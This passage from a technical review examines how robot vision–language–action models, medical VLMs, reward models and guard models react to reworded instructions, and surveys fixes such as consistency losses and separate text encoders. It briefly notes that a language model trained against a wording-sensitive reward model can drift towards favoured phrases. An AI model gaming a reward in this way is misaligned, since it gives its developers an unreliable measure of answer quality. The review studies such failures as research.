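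log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

This quantity is large when the action reveals more about the instruction than the image does.

The method adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, and passes only their final vectors to the action module. Each training example runs through the VLM in two orders. With the order image, queries, instruction, the queries can't draw on the instruction because it comes after them, so they yield a prediction from the image alone. With the order image, instruction, queries, they draw on both and yield the actual policy. The training loss is

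L = 0.7 · L_policy + 0.3 · L_prior − 0.1 · L_ratio

The first two terms penalise wrong movements under the two orders. Errors in the vision-only prediction are used to update the action module but not the VLM, which keeps the shared weights from learning the shortcut. The third term rewards the model when the queries help it predict the instruction. After training, the robot uses only the second order.

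The derivation does not fully justify this third term. The term's queries come from the image-first order, so in principle they contain no information about the instruction beyond what is already in the image. The method improves results, but perhaps not for the reason given in the derivation.

On SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data, the average success rate was 55.2% for the original model, 57.5% with the queries alone and 66.5% with the full method. All three used the same data, so added data can't explain the gain. A control that only trained the model to predict the instruction from the image reached 56.9%. However, these tests vary the scene and the objects rather than the phrasing, and a model that depends more on its instruction could become either more or less sensitive to how that instruction is worded.

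### Subtracting the image's influence

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, also blame the image, but correct for it when the robot chooses an action. Let s(a | o, l) be the model's score (its logit) for action a given the observation o and instruction l, and s(a | o, ∅) its score with no instruction. The difference is what the instruction contributes:

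Δ(a) = s(a | o, l) − s(a | o, ∅)

The method then adds this contribution back with extra weight:

s̃(a) = s(a | o, ∅) + γ · Δ(a), with γ > 1

Suppose a red cup stands near the gripper and the instruction is to reach for a blue one further away. Without the instruction, the scores are 3 for red and 0 for blue. With it, they are 2.5 and 2, so the robot still reaches for red under the ordinary model. The instruction therefore changes the scores by −0.5 and 2. Multiplying these changes by γ = 1.5 and adding them to the scores without the instruction gives 2.25 for red and 3 for blue, so the robot reaches for blue.

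To analyse the method, Zhan and colleagues approximate the score as a sum of a visual part V(o) and a language part L(l). Substituting this into the formula gives

s̃ ≈ V(o) + γ · L(l)

So the visual part keeps its full weight and the language part grows. The difference between two wordings also grows, from L(l) − L(l′) to γ(L(l) − L(l′)). This helps if an unfamiliar wording has a weak effect in the right direction, but does harm if the effect is in the wrong direction.

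In the framework's second component, which does not involve the architecture, a language model writes many rewordings of each training instruction, and the robot model trains on all of them. Zhan and colleagues tested the components separately on LIBERO-Goal, with five kinds of rewritten instruction that keep the task the same. Some rewrites only swap in synonyms, while others use convoluted descriptions, such as "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks" for a wine bottle. The table gives average success.

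| Model | Unchanged | Subtraction only | Rewordings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 45.1% | 49.3% | 66.8% | 65.5% |
| π0.5 | 75.6% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 78.7% |

For π0, most of the improvement came from the added data, and adding subtraction slightly lowered the result. On a milder set of paraphrases, subtraction alone reduced π0's success from 91.3% to 89.9%. For π0.5, the combination was best, but only by about three points. Training on rewordings helped π0.5 more when another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the test instructions. Success on four of the five kinds then rose from 63.3% to 69.4%, and to 70.9% with subtraction added.

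The formula doesn't explain why π0's success with blank instructions rose from 25.2% to 63.4%. If the instruction is blank, the two scores should be the same, so subtraction should change nothing. The models with subtraction were presumably also trained differently, in which case the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction. The rise is also odd evidence of better language use, since a robot without an instruction can only infer the task from the scene.

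Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found a further problem with treating the instruction's influence as a single quantity. In π0.5, the instruction affects the action by two routes. The action module attends to the instruction directly, and it also draws on image tokens that have attended to the names of objects. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects away from their usual places, the robot reached the named object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the direct route, which led the arm to where the object had been during training, raised this to 64. Blocking the route through the image, which led the arm to the object itself, lowered it to zero.

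Multiplying the whole difference by γ strengthens both routes. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the first route and suppressed the second, the robot reached the object in 52.6% of trials on a benchmark of moved objects, up from 22.0%. It is unknown whether the two routes also conflict under paraphrase.

### Encoding the instruction on its own

In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) address the second complaint, that the language input is tied to its wording. They started with VLA-Adapter, whose performance dropped the most among the models Kim and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Para. In VLA-Adapter, a VLM called Qwen processes the image and instruction together and passes the result to an action module.

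They first found that the movement predicted from a paraphrase usually retains some trace of the right task. For each paraphrase, they compared the predicted movement with the movements for the original instructions of all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. The closest match was the correct task 67.5% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

To find what the rewording had changed, they used eight tasks to estimate 32 directions in Qwen's output that separate original instructions from paraphrases. They then removed those directions on the other two tasks. This reduced the gap between the movements for the original and the paraphrase from 0.436 to 0.228 and, in 20 trials, raised success from 55% to 90%. Removing 32 random directions left the gap at 0.439. This is good evidence that rewording shifts Qwen's output similarly across tasks, and that the action module reacts to the shift.

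The image seems to make paraphrase errors worse. Yin and Zhang gave Qwen a fixed dummy image while the action module still received the real one, and success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. They conclude that encoding words and image together is the root cause of these errors.

Their remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR), encodes the instruction separately with T5, a text-only language model whose weights are frozen. Qwen still processes the image, but its text input is always "perform the task". A learned layer converts T5's output to the size the action module expects, and the action module trains from scratch on only the original instructions.

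The point where T5's output enters varies between models. In SmolVLA, a smaller robot model, sending this output straight to the action module gave poor results, so Yin and Zhang inserted it at the VLM's text positions, where it can interact with the image in later layers. In π0.5, which already handled paraphrases well, they kept the instruction and used T5 as a supplement. The table gives success on LIBERO-Goal's original instructions and on LIBERO-Para.

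| Model | Version | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Unchanged | 98.2% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | T5 added, old text route kept | 97.0% | 47.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | GSR | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | Unchanged | 72.0% | 4.5% |
| SmolVLA | T5 added, old text route kept | 76.0% | 13.5% |
| SmolVLA | GSR | 78.0% | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | Retrained without T5 | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | GSR | 91.0% | 75.6% |
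| π0.5 | GSR, trained twice as long | 96.0% | 75.8% |

None of the versions was trained on paraphrases, so added wordings can't explain these gains. The gains are large for the two weaker models but small for π0.5. With the longer training, π0.5's gap between original and paraphrased instructions (20.2 points) was no narrower than the control's (19.4). Each version also comes from a single training run.

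Adding T5 while keeping the old text route barely helped VLA-Adapter. When Yin and Zhang sent a wrong instruction through Qwen and the right one through T5, success fell from 47.3% to 5.1%, so the action module was still relying on Qwen for the instruction.

It is less clear whether the gains come from separating language and vision or from T5 itself. Yin and Zhang also built ParaVLA, a small model that combines the outputs of T5 and an image encoder only in the action module. It succeeded on 92% of original instructions, 91% of simple hand-written paraphrases and 72.5% of LIBERO-Para. When they kept the layout but replaced T5 with the language part of SmolVLA's VLM, success fell to 85% on original instructions and 41% on the hand-written paraphrases. This second version separates language from vision just as fully, so separation alone doesn't prevent paraphrase-induced errors. Yin and Zhang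 suggest that training as part of a VLM damages a language model's representations. If they are right, these errors depend more on how the language encoder was trained than on where its output is combined with the image.

A small trial on a real robot provides little evidence about paraphrases. GSR succeeded in 50% of trials with the original instructions and 40% with paraphrases, most of which only replaced "pick up" with "grasp" or moved an adjective. The unmodified model failed every trial with the original instructions, so paraphrasing could not lower its success rate, and it also failed every trial with paraphrases.

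### The choice of text encoder

CLIP is a useful check on the case for separation, because its text and image encoders never interact before the final comparison. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested seven versions of it on image search. They ran 190 queries against about a million video frames, altered the wording, and compared the two rankings. Their measure is

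Instability = 1 − RBO

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) measures agreement between ranked lists, giving more weight to the top. Paraphrases and synonyms left very little overlap in any version. Even adding a full stop to a query changed the results.

The choice of encoder did matter. The version that used the large language model Llama 3 as its text encoder tolerated paraphrases somewhat better than the others, but did poorly on queries reduced to keywords. Another version, FARE2, has the same architecture as the largest standard CLIP in the test, but its developers had fine-tuned it on small changes to the characters in the text. It was significantly more stable overall, which suggests that training, rather than size, made the difference. Tran and Rossetto note that CLIP is trained only to match captions with pictures, which a model can often do from the words present without relying much on how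 they fit together.

The measure is strict because it counts any reshuffling of results as instability, even if the new results are just as good, and in a collection of a million frames many images fit a query about equally well. The Llama version also differs from the rest in more than its text encoder. Still, CLIP is not among the most robust designs, as we would expect it to be if separation protected a model from rewording.

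### Errors that arise before fusion

Some errors are present in the language model before any image is involved. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) tested three world-action models, which predict future camera images along with the robot's actions. They described each goal by the final position of either the object to be moved (target-first) or the other object (reference-first). For example, a target-first instruction is to move the mustard bottle so that it is to the right of the raisin box. The reference-first version is to move the bottle so that the box is to its left, which requires the same movement.

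The robots reached a stable arrangement 12.2 percentage points less often with reference-first wording than with target-first wording. The experiment covered 12 goals and 864 trials, including trials with short direct commands. The difference was much larger for some goals. With the mustard bottle, the three models together succeeded in 20 of 24 trials with target-first wording and 2 of 24 with reference-first wording. Reference-first wording did better for placing a cube behind a bowl, but in at least one of those successes the robot had moved the bowl instead of the cube.

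To find where the errors began, Abbas and colleagues questioned the language models inside the robots directly. Each model had to name the object to move, the reference object and the final relation. The table shows how many answers out of ten were correct from text alone, and the accuracy on reference-first instructions when the questions also included camera images and viewpoint descriptions.

| Robot model | Target-first, text only | Reference-first, text only | Reference-first, with images |
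|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 10 | 10 | 89.9% |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8 | 4 | 23.3% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 10 | 4 | 41.7% |

FLUX is the most informative case. It uses its language model only for text and processes images separately, so its last figure comes from a test outside the robot's normal operation. Given text alone, the language model got six of the ten reference-first instructions wrong, reversing the relation each time. Changing where language and vision are combined wouldn't correct an instruction that the encoder has already misread. Nano's language model, by contrast, answered every question correctly from text and made errors only once images were present, as Yin and Zhang's theory would predict.

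Abbas and colleagues point out that neither test shows what caused the robots' failures. Nano's language model interpreted the reference-first mustard instruction correctly even with images, but the robot failed in all eight trials with that instruction and succeeded in all eight with the target-first version. In that case, the fault is probably in how the robot turns a correct interpretation into movement.

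### When instructions and images conflict

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether the image or the instruction decides what a robot does. Xie and Alanwar started OpenVLA-OFT in the scene for one task and gave it the instruction for another task that was also possible there. On LIBERO-Goal, it carried out the instruction in 97% of trials, whether they used the original sentence or a paraphrase. On LIBERO-Object, where the arrangement of objects reveals the task, the same design followed the instruction in 0 to 1% of trials and did the scene's usual task instead. A single model trained on all the suites showed the same difference between LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object.

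The architecture therefore doesn't determine whether the image dominates. That seems to depend on how much information the instruction adds to the scene in the training data. Lian and colleagues partly agree, and call collecting data from ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution. The training recipe also matters. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 followed the new instruction in 28% of trials, did the scene's usual task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%.

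Xie and Alanwar tried to confirm the role of the data by making the image predict the task on LIBERO-Goal. They fine-tuned a model on images marked with a coloured square, using one colour per task. The model never learned to use the square, and still followed conflicting instructions in 92% of trials, against 93% for a model trained without squares. Making the image predict the task was evidently not enough to make the model rely on it over the instruction. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the base model's existing ability to use language, which meant that learning a second cue would have helped little in training.

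The high score with paraphrases is encouraging, but it seems at odds with OpenVLA-OFT's large drop on LIBERO-Para. The most likely explanation is that these paraphrases were easier than those in LIBERO-Para, where replaced object names caused most of the losses. A model can thus follow language faithfully, handle ordinary rewording and still fail when someone calls the stove a range. A better encoder or more varied training instructions would address such errors more directly than weakening the image.

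In question answering, models can instead rely too much on language. Xie and Alanwar showed six VLMs an image of a marker on a ruled line, along with a sentence giving the marker's approximate position, and made the image and sentence disagree slightly. All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but still not enough. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the middle of the range stated in the sentence. Amplifying language in such a model would make it rely even less on the image.

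### The cost of a new architecture

Zhang and colleagues' adjustment to the two routes in π0.5 works on a model that is already trained, but the other redesigns involved substantial training. Lian and colleagues trained LangForce for 50,000 steps on eight H100 GPUs. Running every example in two orders adds computation during training, though the two orders can share the image computation, and the trained robot runs no slower. Zhan and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps, and their subtraction requires computing a second set of scores without the instruction each time the robot chooses its actions.

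GSR leaves the VLM frozen but discards what the action module has learned. Retraining the module took 50,000 steps on eight consumer GPUs for VLA-Adapter. For π0.5, the standard schedule of 6,250 larger steps on eight data-centre GPUs left the model slightly worse on its original instructions, and Yin and Zhang had to double the number of steps to reach 96%. ParaVLA takes little compute to run because it encodes each instruction only once per task, but a larger image encoder didn't bring the improvement that usually comes with larger VLMs. Fine-tuning an existing model with LoRA on paraphrased instructions avoids replacing any of its parts.

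Redesigning a medical VLM this way would probably take more work. GSR is practical for robots because the action module is a separate part that engineers can replace. In MedGemma, the same layers combine the words with the X-ray and produce the answer, so changing how language enters would mean retraining the main model and rechecking its medical accuracy.

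## Training on paraphrases and penalising inconsistent answers

Fine-tuning on paraphrases changes a model's training data but not its architecture. The argument for it is that models are sensitive to wording because their training data contained too few wordings. For example, LIBERO's training instructions use only one name for each object.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews studies in which larger model size and ordinary instruction tuning raised average performance but seemed to leave sensitivity to wording largely intact. In Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose slightly with size, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 for the 70-billion one. Training on more wordings can help a great deal, as Zhan and colleagues found with the robot model π0.

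### Augmentation and consistency losses

The simplest method is augmentation, which gives the model a paraphrase q′ of each training question q, with the same correct answer y:

L_aug = −log p(y | x, q) − log p(y | x, q′)

This loss trains the model to answer each wording correctly but never compares the two. A consistency loss does compare them, and it needs no correct answer. Let p and p′ be the model's output distributions for the two wordings. One common choice is the symmetric KL divergence, the measure that the pair penalty applies to attention maps:

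L_KL = ½ [KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)]

Another is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, p̄ = (p + p′) / 2:

L_JS = ½ [KL(p ‖ p̄) + KL(p′ ‖ p̄)]

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for one wording and 40% for the other. The two KL divergences are 0.55 and 0.75, and their mean, L_KL, is 0.65. The average of the two distributions gives "yes" a probability of 65%. The KL divergences from that average are 0.17 and 0.13, and their mean, L_JS, is 0.15. Both losses are zero when the distributions match.

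For yes/no questions, L_KL equals half the difference in the probability of "yes" times the difference in the margin. It therefore has no upper limit, whereas L_JS can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The pleural effusion example, with margins of 8.75 and −0.625, has an L_KL of 3.05 and an L_JS of 0.31. A fall in the margin from 8 to 3 gives an L_KL of only 0.12 because "yes" remains very probable, so the loss mostly penalises changes that put the answer in doubt.

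Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, combined augmentation with a consistency loss for voice assistants. Their models had to identify what a user wanted, such as setting an alarm, and label the words that gave details such as the time. The method, PPCL, minimises

L = λ₁ L_original + λ₂ L_reworded + λ₃ L_JS

The first two terms penalise wrong outputs for the original and reworded requests. For synonyms, the JS term compares the two outputs token by token and averages the results. For paraphrases, which can change the number of tokens, PPCL averages each output's distributions over all its tokens before comparing them. This removes the need to align tokens but discards their order, so two outputs with the same labels in different places could go unpenalised.

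An ablation on LLaMA-7B measures what each term contributes, using the share of performance that the model lost when the researchers reworded the requests.

| Training | Synonyms: intent | Synonyms: details | Paraphrases: intent | Paraphrases: details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests only | 13.9% | 9.7% | 8.6% | 16.1% |
| JS term added | 12.1% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| 5,000–6,000 reworded requests added | 5.6% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
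| Both added (PPCL) | 3.7% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| About 50,000 reworded requests added, no JS term | 4.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% |

The JS consistency loss did little by itself. Augmentation brought most of the improvement, and adding the JS loss increased it further. For paraphrases, however, using many more of them worked as well as adding the loss, or better, so the loss looks most useful when paraphrases are scarce. Sadrieh found that PPCL enforced consistency only on data like that used in training.

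Training on more wordings can also produce conflicting changes to the model. Sadrieh separately computed each wording's gradient, the change that training on it would make to each of the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings would have changed the value in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as standard training does, cancelled about a fifth of their total size. One of Sadrieh's remedies, Prompt-TIES, finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the changes in that direction.

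### Collapse and how to prevent it

Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma-4B with the symmetric KL loss alone, hoping that making its answers consistent would also make them correct. Within one pass through the data, the model was answering "yes" to every question, and its accuracy had fallen from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions for which "yes" was correct.

The consistency loss is exactly zero for a model that answers every question correctly with the same confidence under both wordings, but it is also zero for a model that always says "yes" with the same confidence. The loss therefore doesn't favour the correct model, and the constant answer is easier to learn because it requires no information from the X-ray.

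To prevent this collapse, they added an accuracy term:

L = L_KL + λ [−log p(y) − log p′(y)], with λ = 1

Suppose a collapsed model always assigns "yes" a probability of 99%. The accuracy term is 0.02 when the correct answer is "yes" but 9.2 when it is "no". If half the answers are "no", the constant output with the lowest average accuracy term is 50% for each answer, which gives 1.39 per pair. A model that assigns the correct answer 90% under both wordings reduces this to 0.21, so the loss now favours distinguishing the cases. The model trained with this loss answered "yes" to 76 of the 158 test questions and "no" to 82, close to the true split of 79 each.

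The accuracy term stops a model from giving the same answer to every question, but the model can still do well by exploiting patterns in the questions. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) describes medical models, some fine-tuned for paraphrase consistency. The models with the lowest flip rates also had the largest share of answers that stayed the same without the image.

Because labels are expensive, some researchers have looked for other ways to avoid collapse. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) used the model's majority answer in place of the correct one. They put each example into 4 to 15 templates. If more than half produced the same answer, they trained the model to give that answer in all of them. Otherwise, they skipped the example. They also added a loss term that pulled the output distributions of minority and less confident templates towards those of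 the most confident majority templates.

Across 11 language datasets, this method raised agreement between templates by 11.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. Average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose by 8.9 points, and the majority labels alone accounted for 8.4 of those points. But the method also reinforces wrong majority labels. These were common on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

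A model can avoid collapse even when trained without labels or votes. In *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B when its answers to two logically equivalent questions about a photograph agreed. With this reward alone, the share of question pairs it answered entirely correctly rose from 33.2% to 61.7%. Adding an accuracy reward based on GPT-4.1's answers, which were often wrong, raised the share to 64.4%.

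The kind of question probably explains much of the difference from MedGemma. In one example, "Has the batter hit the ball?" is paired with a question about whether the ball is flying towards or away from the batter. The consistent answers are "yes" and "away", so a model can't earn the reward by giving the same reply to every question, as it could with ordinary paraphrases of a yes/no question. Some of the gain may also come from general practice at answering visual questions, because accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 64.4% to 75.5% with the consistency reward alone.

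### The MedGemma experiment

Sadanandan and Behzadan used the combined loss to train MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of yes/no questions about Boston X-rays. They put LoRA adapters in layers 15 to 19, around the layer where they had found Feature 3818, and left the image encoder unchanged. Training took little compute, since three passes through the pairs in batches of eight required fewer than 200 updates. They tested the model on 158 other Boston questions and, without further training, on 250 questions from PadChest, the Spanish collection. The answer to half of the PadChest questions was "yes".

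| | Boston: before | Boston: after | Spain: before | Spain: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Mean margin difference | 1.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

On the Boston questions, flips fell from 23 to 7, but correct answers also fell, from 133 to 130. The Spanish results are more encouraging because the improvement in consistency carried over to images from another country and accuracy rose slightly.

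With only 158 questions, seven flips are compatible with a true flip rate from about 2% to 9%. The reduction is still unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers' significance test treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models answered the same questions. But even if all seven flips were on questions that the other model answered consistently, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.005.

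The accuracy result is less certain. A difference of three questions is well within chance variation, but 158 questions are too few to rule out a real loss of several points, which would matter in radiology. The Spanish figures are also odd, since neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 is a whole number. It is also unclear how the researchers chose the Boston test questions. One passage describes an evaluation set of 200 pairs chosen because their margins were close to zero, which would make flips unusually common.

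*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) contains a larger test on PadChest, in which an adapter called Targeted LoRA reduced the flip rate from 74% to 13% (114 of 861 predictions). The reduction was bigger than on the 250 questions, but the flip rate was higher both before and after training.

Sadanandan and Behzadan's experiment doesn't show how much the consistency loss contributed, because they don't report a model trained on the accuracy term alone. That term gives the model the correct answer for both wordings, which is augmentation. In the ablation by Qiang and colleagues, augmentation accounted for most of the improvement.

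Unexpectedly, adapters in the early layers worked best. On 355 validation questions, adapters in layers 0 to 10 reduced the mean margin difference from 1.87 to 0.26, compared with 0.38 for layers 15 to 19 and 0.70 for layers 25 to 33. The larger number of layers in the early range doesn't explain its advantage over the middle one, since adapters in just layers 5 to 9 reached 0.30, while adapters in all 34 layers reached 0.34.

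Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early adapters stop the sensitivity from developing, while later ones have to correct it. On this view, Feature 3818 shows where the effect of wording becomes visible, which need not be the best place to intervene. The choice of layers may matter little in practice, since every choice eliminated all flips on the validation questions.

### Training a model to compare wordings

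*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) makes comparing wordings part of the task. Each training example contains a multiple-choice question and a paraphrase of it. The instructions tell the model to restate the question, write its own paraphrase, and check that the same option is still correct before answering. Choi trained three small language models this way with LoRA. The models learn the check as a reasoning habit, without a consistency loss.

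The benchmark draws on existing tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every question, and Llama-3.1-8B answered each of the three wordings eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi kept only the questions for which all eight answers were correct on just one or two of the three wordings. This left about 10,300 of the 31,600 questions.

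To measure consistency, Choi takes the standard deviation s_i of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of question *i*, and computes

XParaCon = −log₂[(1/n) Σ_i s_i]

An increase of 1 means that the average standard deviation has halved. The table shows each model before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: XParaCon | Maths: accuracy | Maths: XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
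| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

Llama's improvement on general knowledge is the largest, with the average standard deviation falling from 0.22 to 0.16. But the benchmark includes only questions on which Llama's performance varied with the wording, so its starting score is artificially low. Almost any retraining would change which questions cause this variation, and Llama's score would probably rise even if it were no more robust in general. The other two models don't have this problem, and their gains on general knowledge are much smaller.

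On maths, Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, which Choi calls a minor decline, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. Before fine-tuning, Mistral had a better maths XParaCon than Llama even though it was less than half as accurate, because a model that gets a question wrong in every wording has a standard deviation of zero. Choi compares the fine-tuned models only with the originals. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions might have produced some of the same gains.

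### Models that judge other models

Reward models score language models' responses as well as robots' behaviour. If the score depends on wording, training can push a language model towards favoured phrases instead of better answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models by altering existing pairs of good and bad responses in 28 ways that should leave their ranking unchanged. The alterations included paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and swapped answer formats. After certain changes, some reward models did worse than random guessing.

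To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response y as ỹ and minimised

L = (R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where x is now the prompt, R is the model's score, s is the score in the training data, and α is 10. The second term would be zero for a model that gave every response the same score, and the first term prevents that. They compared this regularised model with plain augmentation, which replaces the second term with (R(x, ỹ) − s)². The table gives the share of pairs each model ranked correctly after the alterations, with the share before them in brackets.

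| Kind of prompt | Standard | Augmentation | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.3% (93.6%) | 80.8% (93.0%) | 82.6% (90.5%) |
| Difficult chat | 54.1% (70.6%) | 54.6% (67.5%) | 57.7% (66.4%) |
| Safety | 75.3% (84.6%) | 72.6% (79.8%) | 73.1% (78.9%) |
| Maths and coding | 65.9% (86.6%) | 67.0% (85.2%) | 69.1% (84.9%) |

Regularisation lowered accuracy on the original pairs and raised it on the altered ones, except on safety prompts, where it lowered both. The drop in accuracy between original and altered pairs can therefore overstate the benefit of regularisation. On safety prompts, this drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs than on the altered ones.

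The training transferred surprisingly well to other kinds of change. Although it used only paraphrases, the drop caused by all the other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points on difficult chat prompts. The drop caused by paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4, and on maths and coding it grew from 4.9 to 5.5. Penalising differences between paraphrases may work partly by making the scores less sensitive to surface details in general.

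The regularised model was also more useful in practice. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses per prompt, and in some tests used the selected responses for further training. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the regularised model's results to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons.

Guard models have a narrower job, which is to decide whether a chatbot's response is safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that a guard model could give the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to count as safe. They trained six guard models without labels. For each response, they generated a set of paraphrases, computed one target score p̂ for the whole set, and used LoRA to pull every score p_i towards it:

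L = (1/n) Σ_i |p_i − p̂|

Training a model to give every paraphrase the average of their scores can reverse the classification that most of them received. If a model scores five paraphrases at 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, it classifies three of them as unsafe. But the average is 0.52, which is above the threshold, so training towards it would teach the model to classify all five as safe.

Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target according to the skew of the scores, which they measure from the quartiles after converting the scores to log-odds. When a few scores lie far above the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.25 in this example. When a few lie far below, it is the 75th percentile. When the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th, a slightly cautious choice.

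Averaging often produced the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores towards "safe". In some models, no response remained in the confidently unsafe range, and accuracy fell slightly. With the skew-based target, accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points for the three larger models and 1.4 for the three smaller ones. Resistance to outliers can't fully explain this gain, because the median also resists them but lowered accuracy. The cautious choice for evenly spread scores may matter as much.

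Flip rates fell in all six models. In the larger version of IBM's Granite Guardian, for example, the rate fell from 27.9% to 9.1%. The smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma had the lowest rate after training, 6.5%, but was still right only 49% of the time on a test with two possible answers. Results were more mixed on styles that the training hadn't included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six models reversed confident "unsafe" verdicts less often, but three reversed confident "safe" verdicts more often. A chatbot filtered by one of those three would block more harmless replies because of their style.

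The training also depends on the paraphrases keeping the original meaning. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote and checked them. On a standard benchmark, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted as equivalent had been rated very similar by people. A stricter confidence threshold raised this to 92% but missed almost all the genuine matches. The rate may be better for generated paraphrases, most of which should be close to the original, but errors remain likely. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would still admit people with permission. Augmentation with such a pair gives one sentence a doubtful label, while a consistency loss directly trains the model to ignore the difference in meaning.

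## Contrastive learning on paraphrases

Consistency losses compare only a model's outputs, so its internal states can still differ between paraphrases. Supporters of contrastive learning think these states need to change, because models tend to group prompts more by shared words or layout than by shared meaning. If so, a model trained on paraphrases may learn a separate way to reach the answer for each wording, and a new wording may not trigger any of them.

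Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, found this pattern in three small language models playing a text game about tidying a house. They presented each situation in four formats: two lists in different orders, a version with tags, and ordinary prose. They then compared the models' internal vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was above 0.99 for different situations in the same format, but between 0.38 and 0.55 for the same situation in two formats. Training on all four formats made success more even across them, but similarity between formats stayed between 0.37 and 0.50.

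These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary paraphrases, which differ much less in layout. Aissi and colleagues also apply their training loss at the first token of the prompt. If they measured similarity there too, the figures partly reflect different opening words, such as "Possible" in one format and "Goal" in another.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly two language models represent the same sentences, then gave one of them paraphrased or scrambled versions. Paraphrasing reduced the match more than scrambling the words did in the first layer, but less in deeper layers. Overall, the match fell from 0.47 to 0.44 with paraphrases and to 0.22 with scrambled words. Shared words seem to dominate early in the computation, while meaning matters more later.

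### The loss and the role of hard negatives

A contrastive loss starts from one input, the anchor. It also needs a positive, which has the same meaning as the anchor, and one or more negatives, which have different meanings. If h, h⁺ and h_j⁻ are the model's internal vectors for these inputs, the standard loss is

L = −log [exp(s(h, h⁺) / τ) / (exp(s(h, h⁺) / τ) + Σ_j exp(s(h, h_j⁻) / τ))]

where s(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) is the cosine similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of all the candidates, so the loss falls as the positive moves closer to the anchor and the negatives move away. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

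Suppose the anchor is "Is there pleural effusion?" and the positive is "Is there fluid around the lungs?". One negative is an unrelated question, "Is the heart enlarged?". Another is "Is there pericardial effusion?", which differs from the anchor by one word but asks about fluid around the heart. This second negative is a hard negative because the model is likely to place it close to the anchor.

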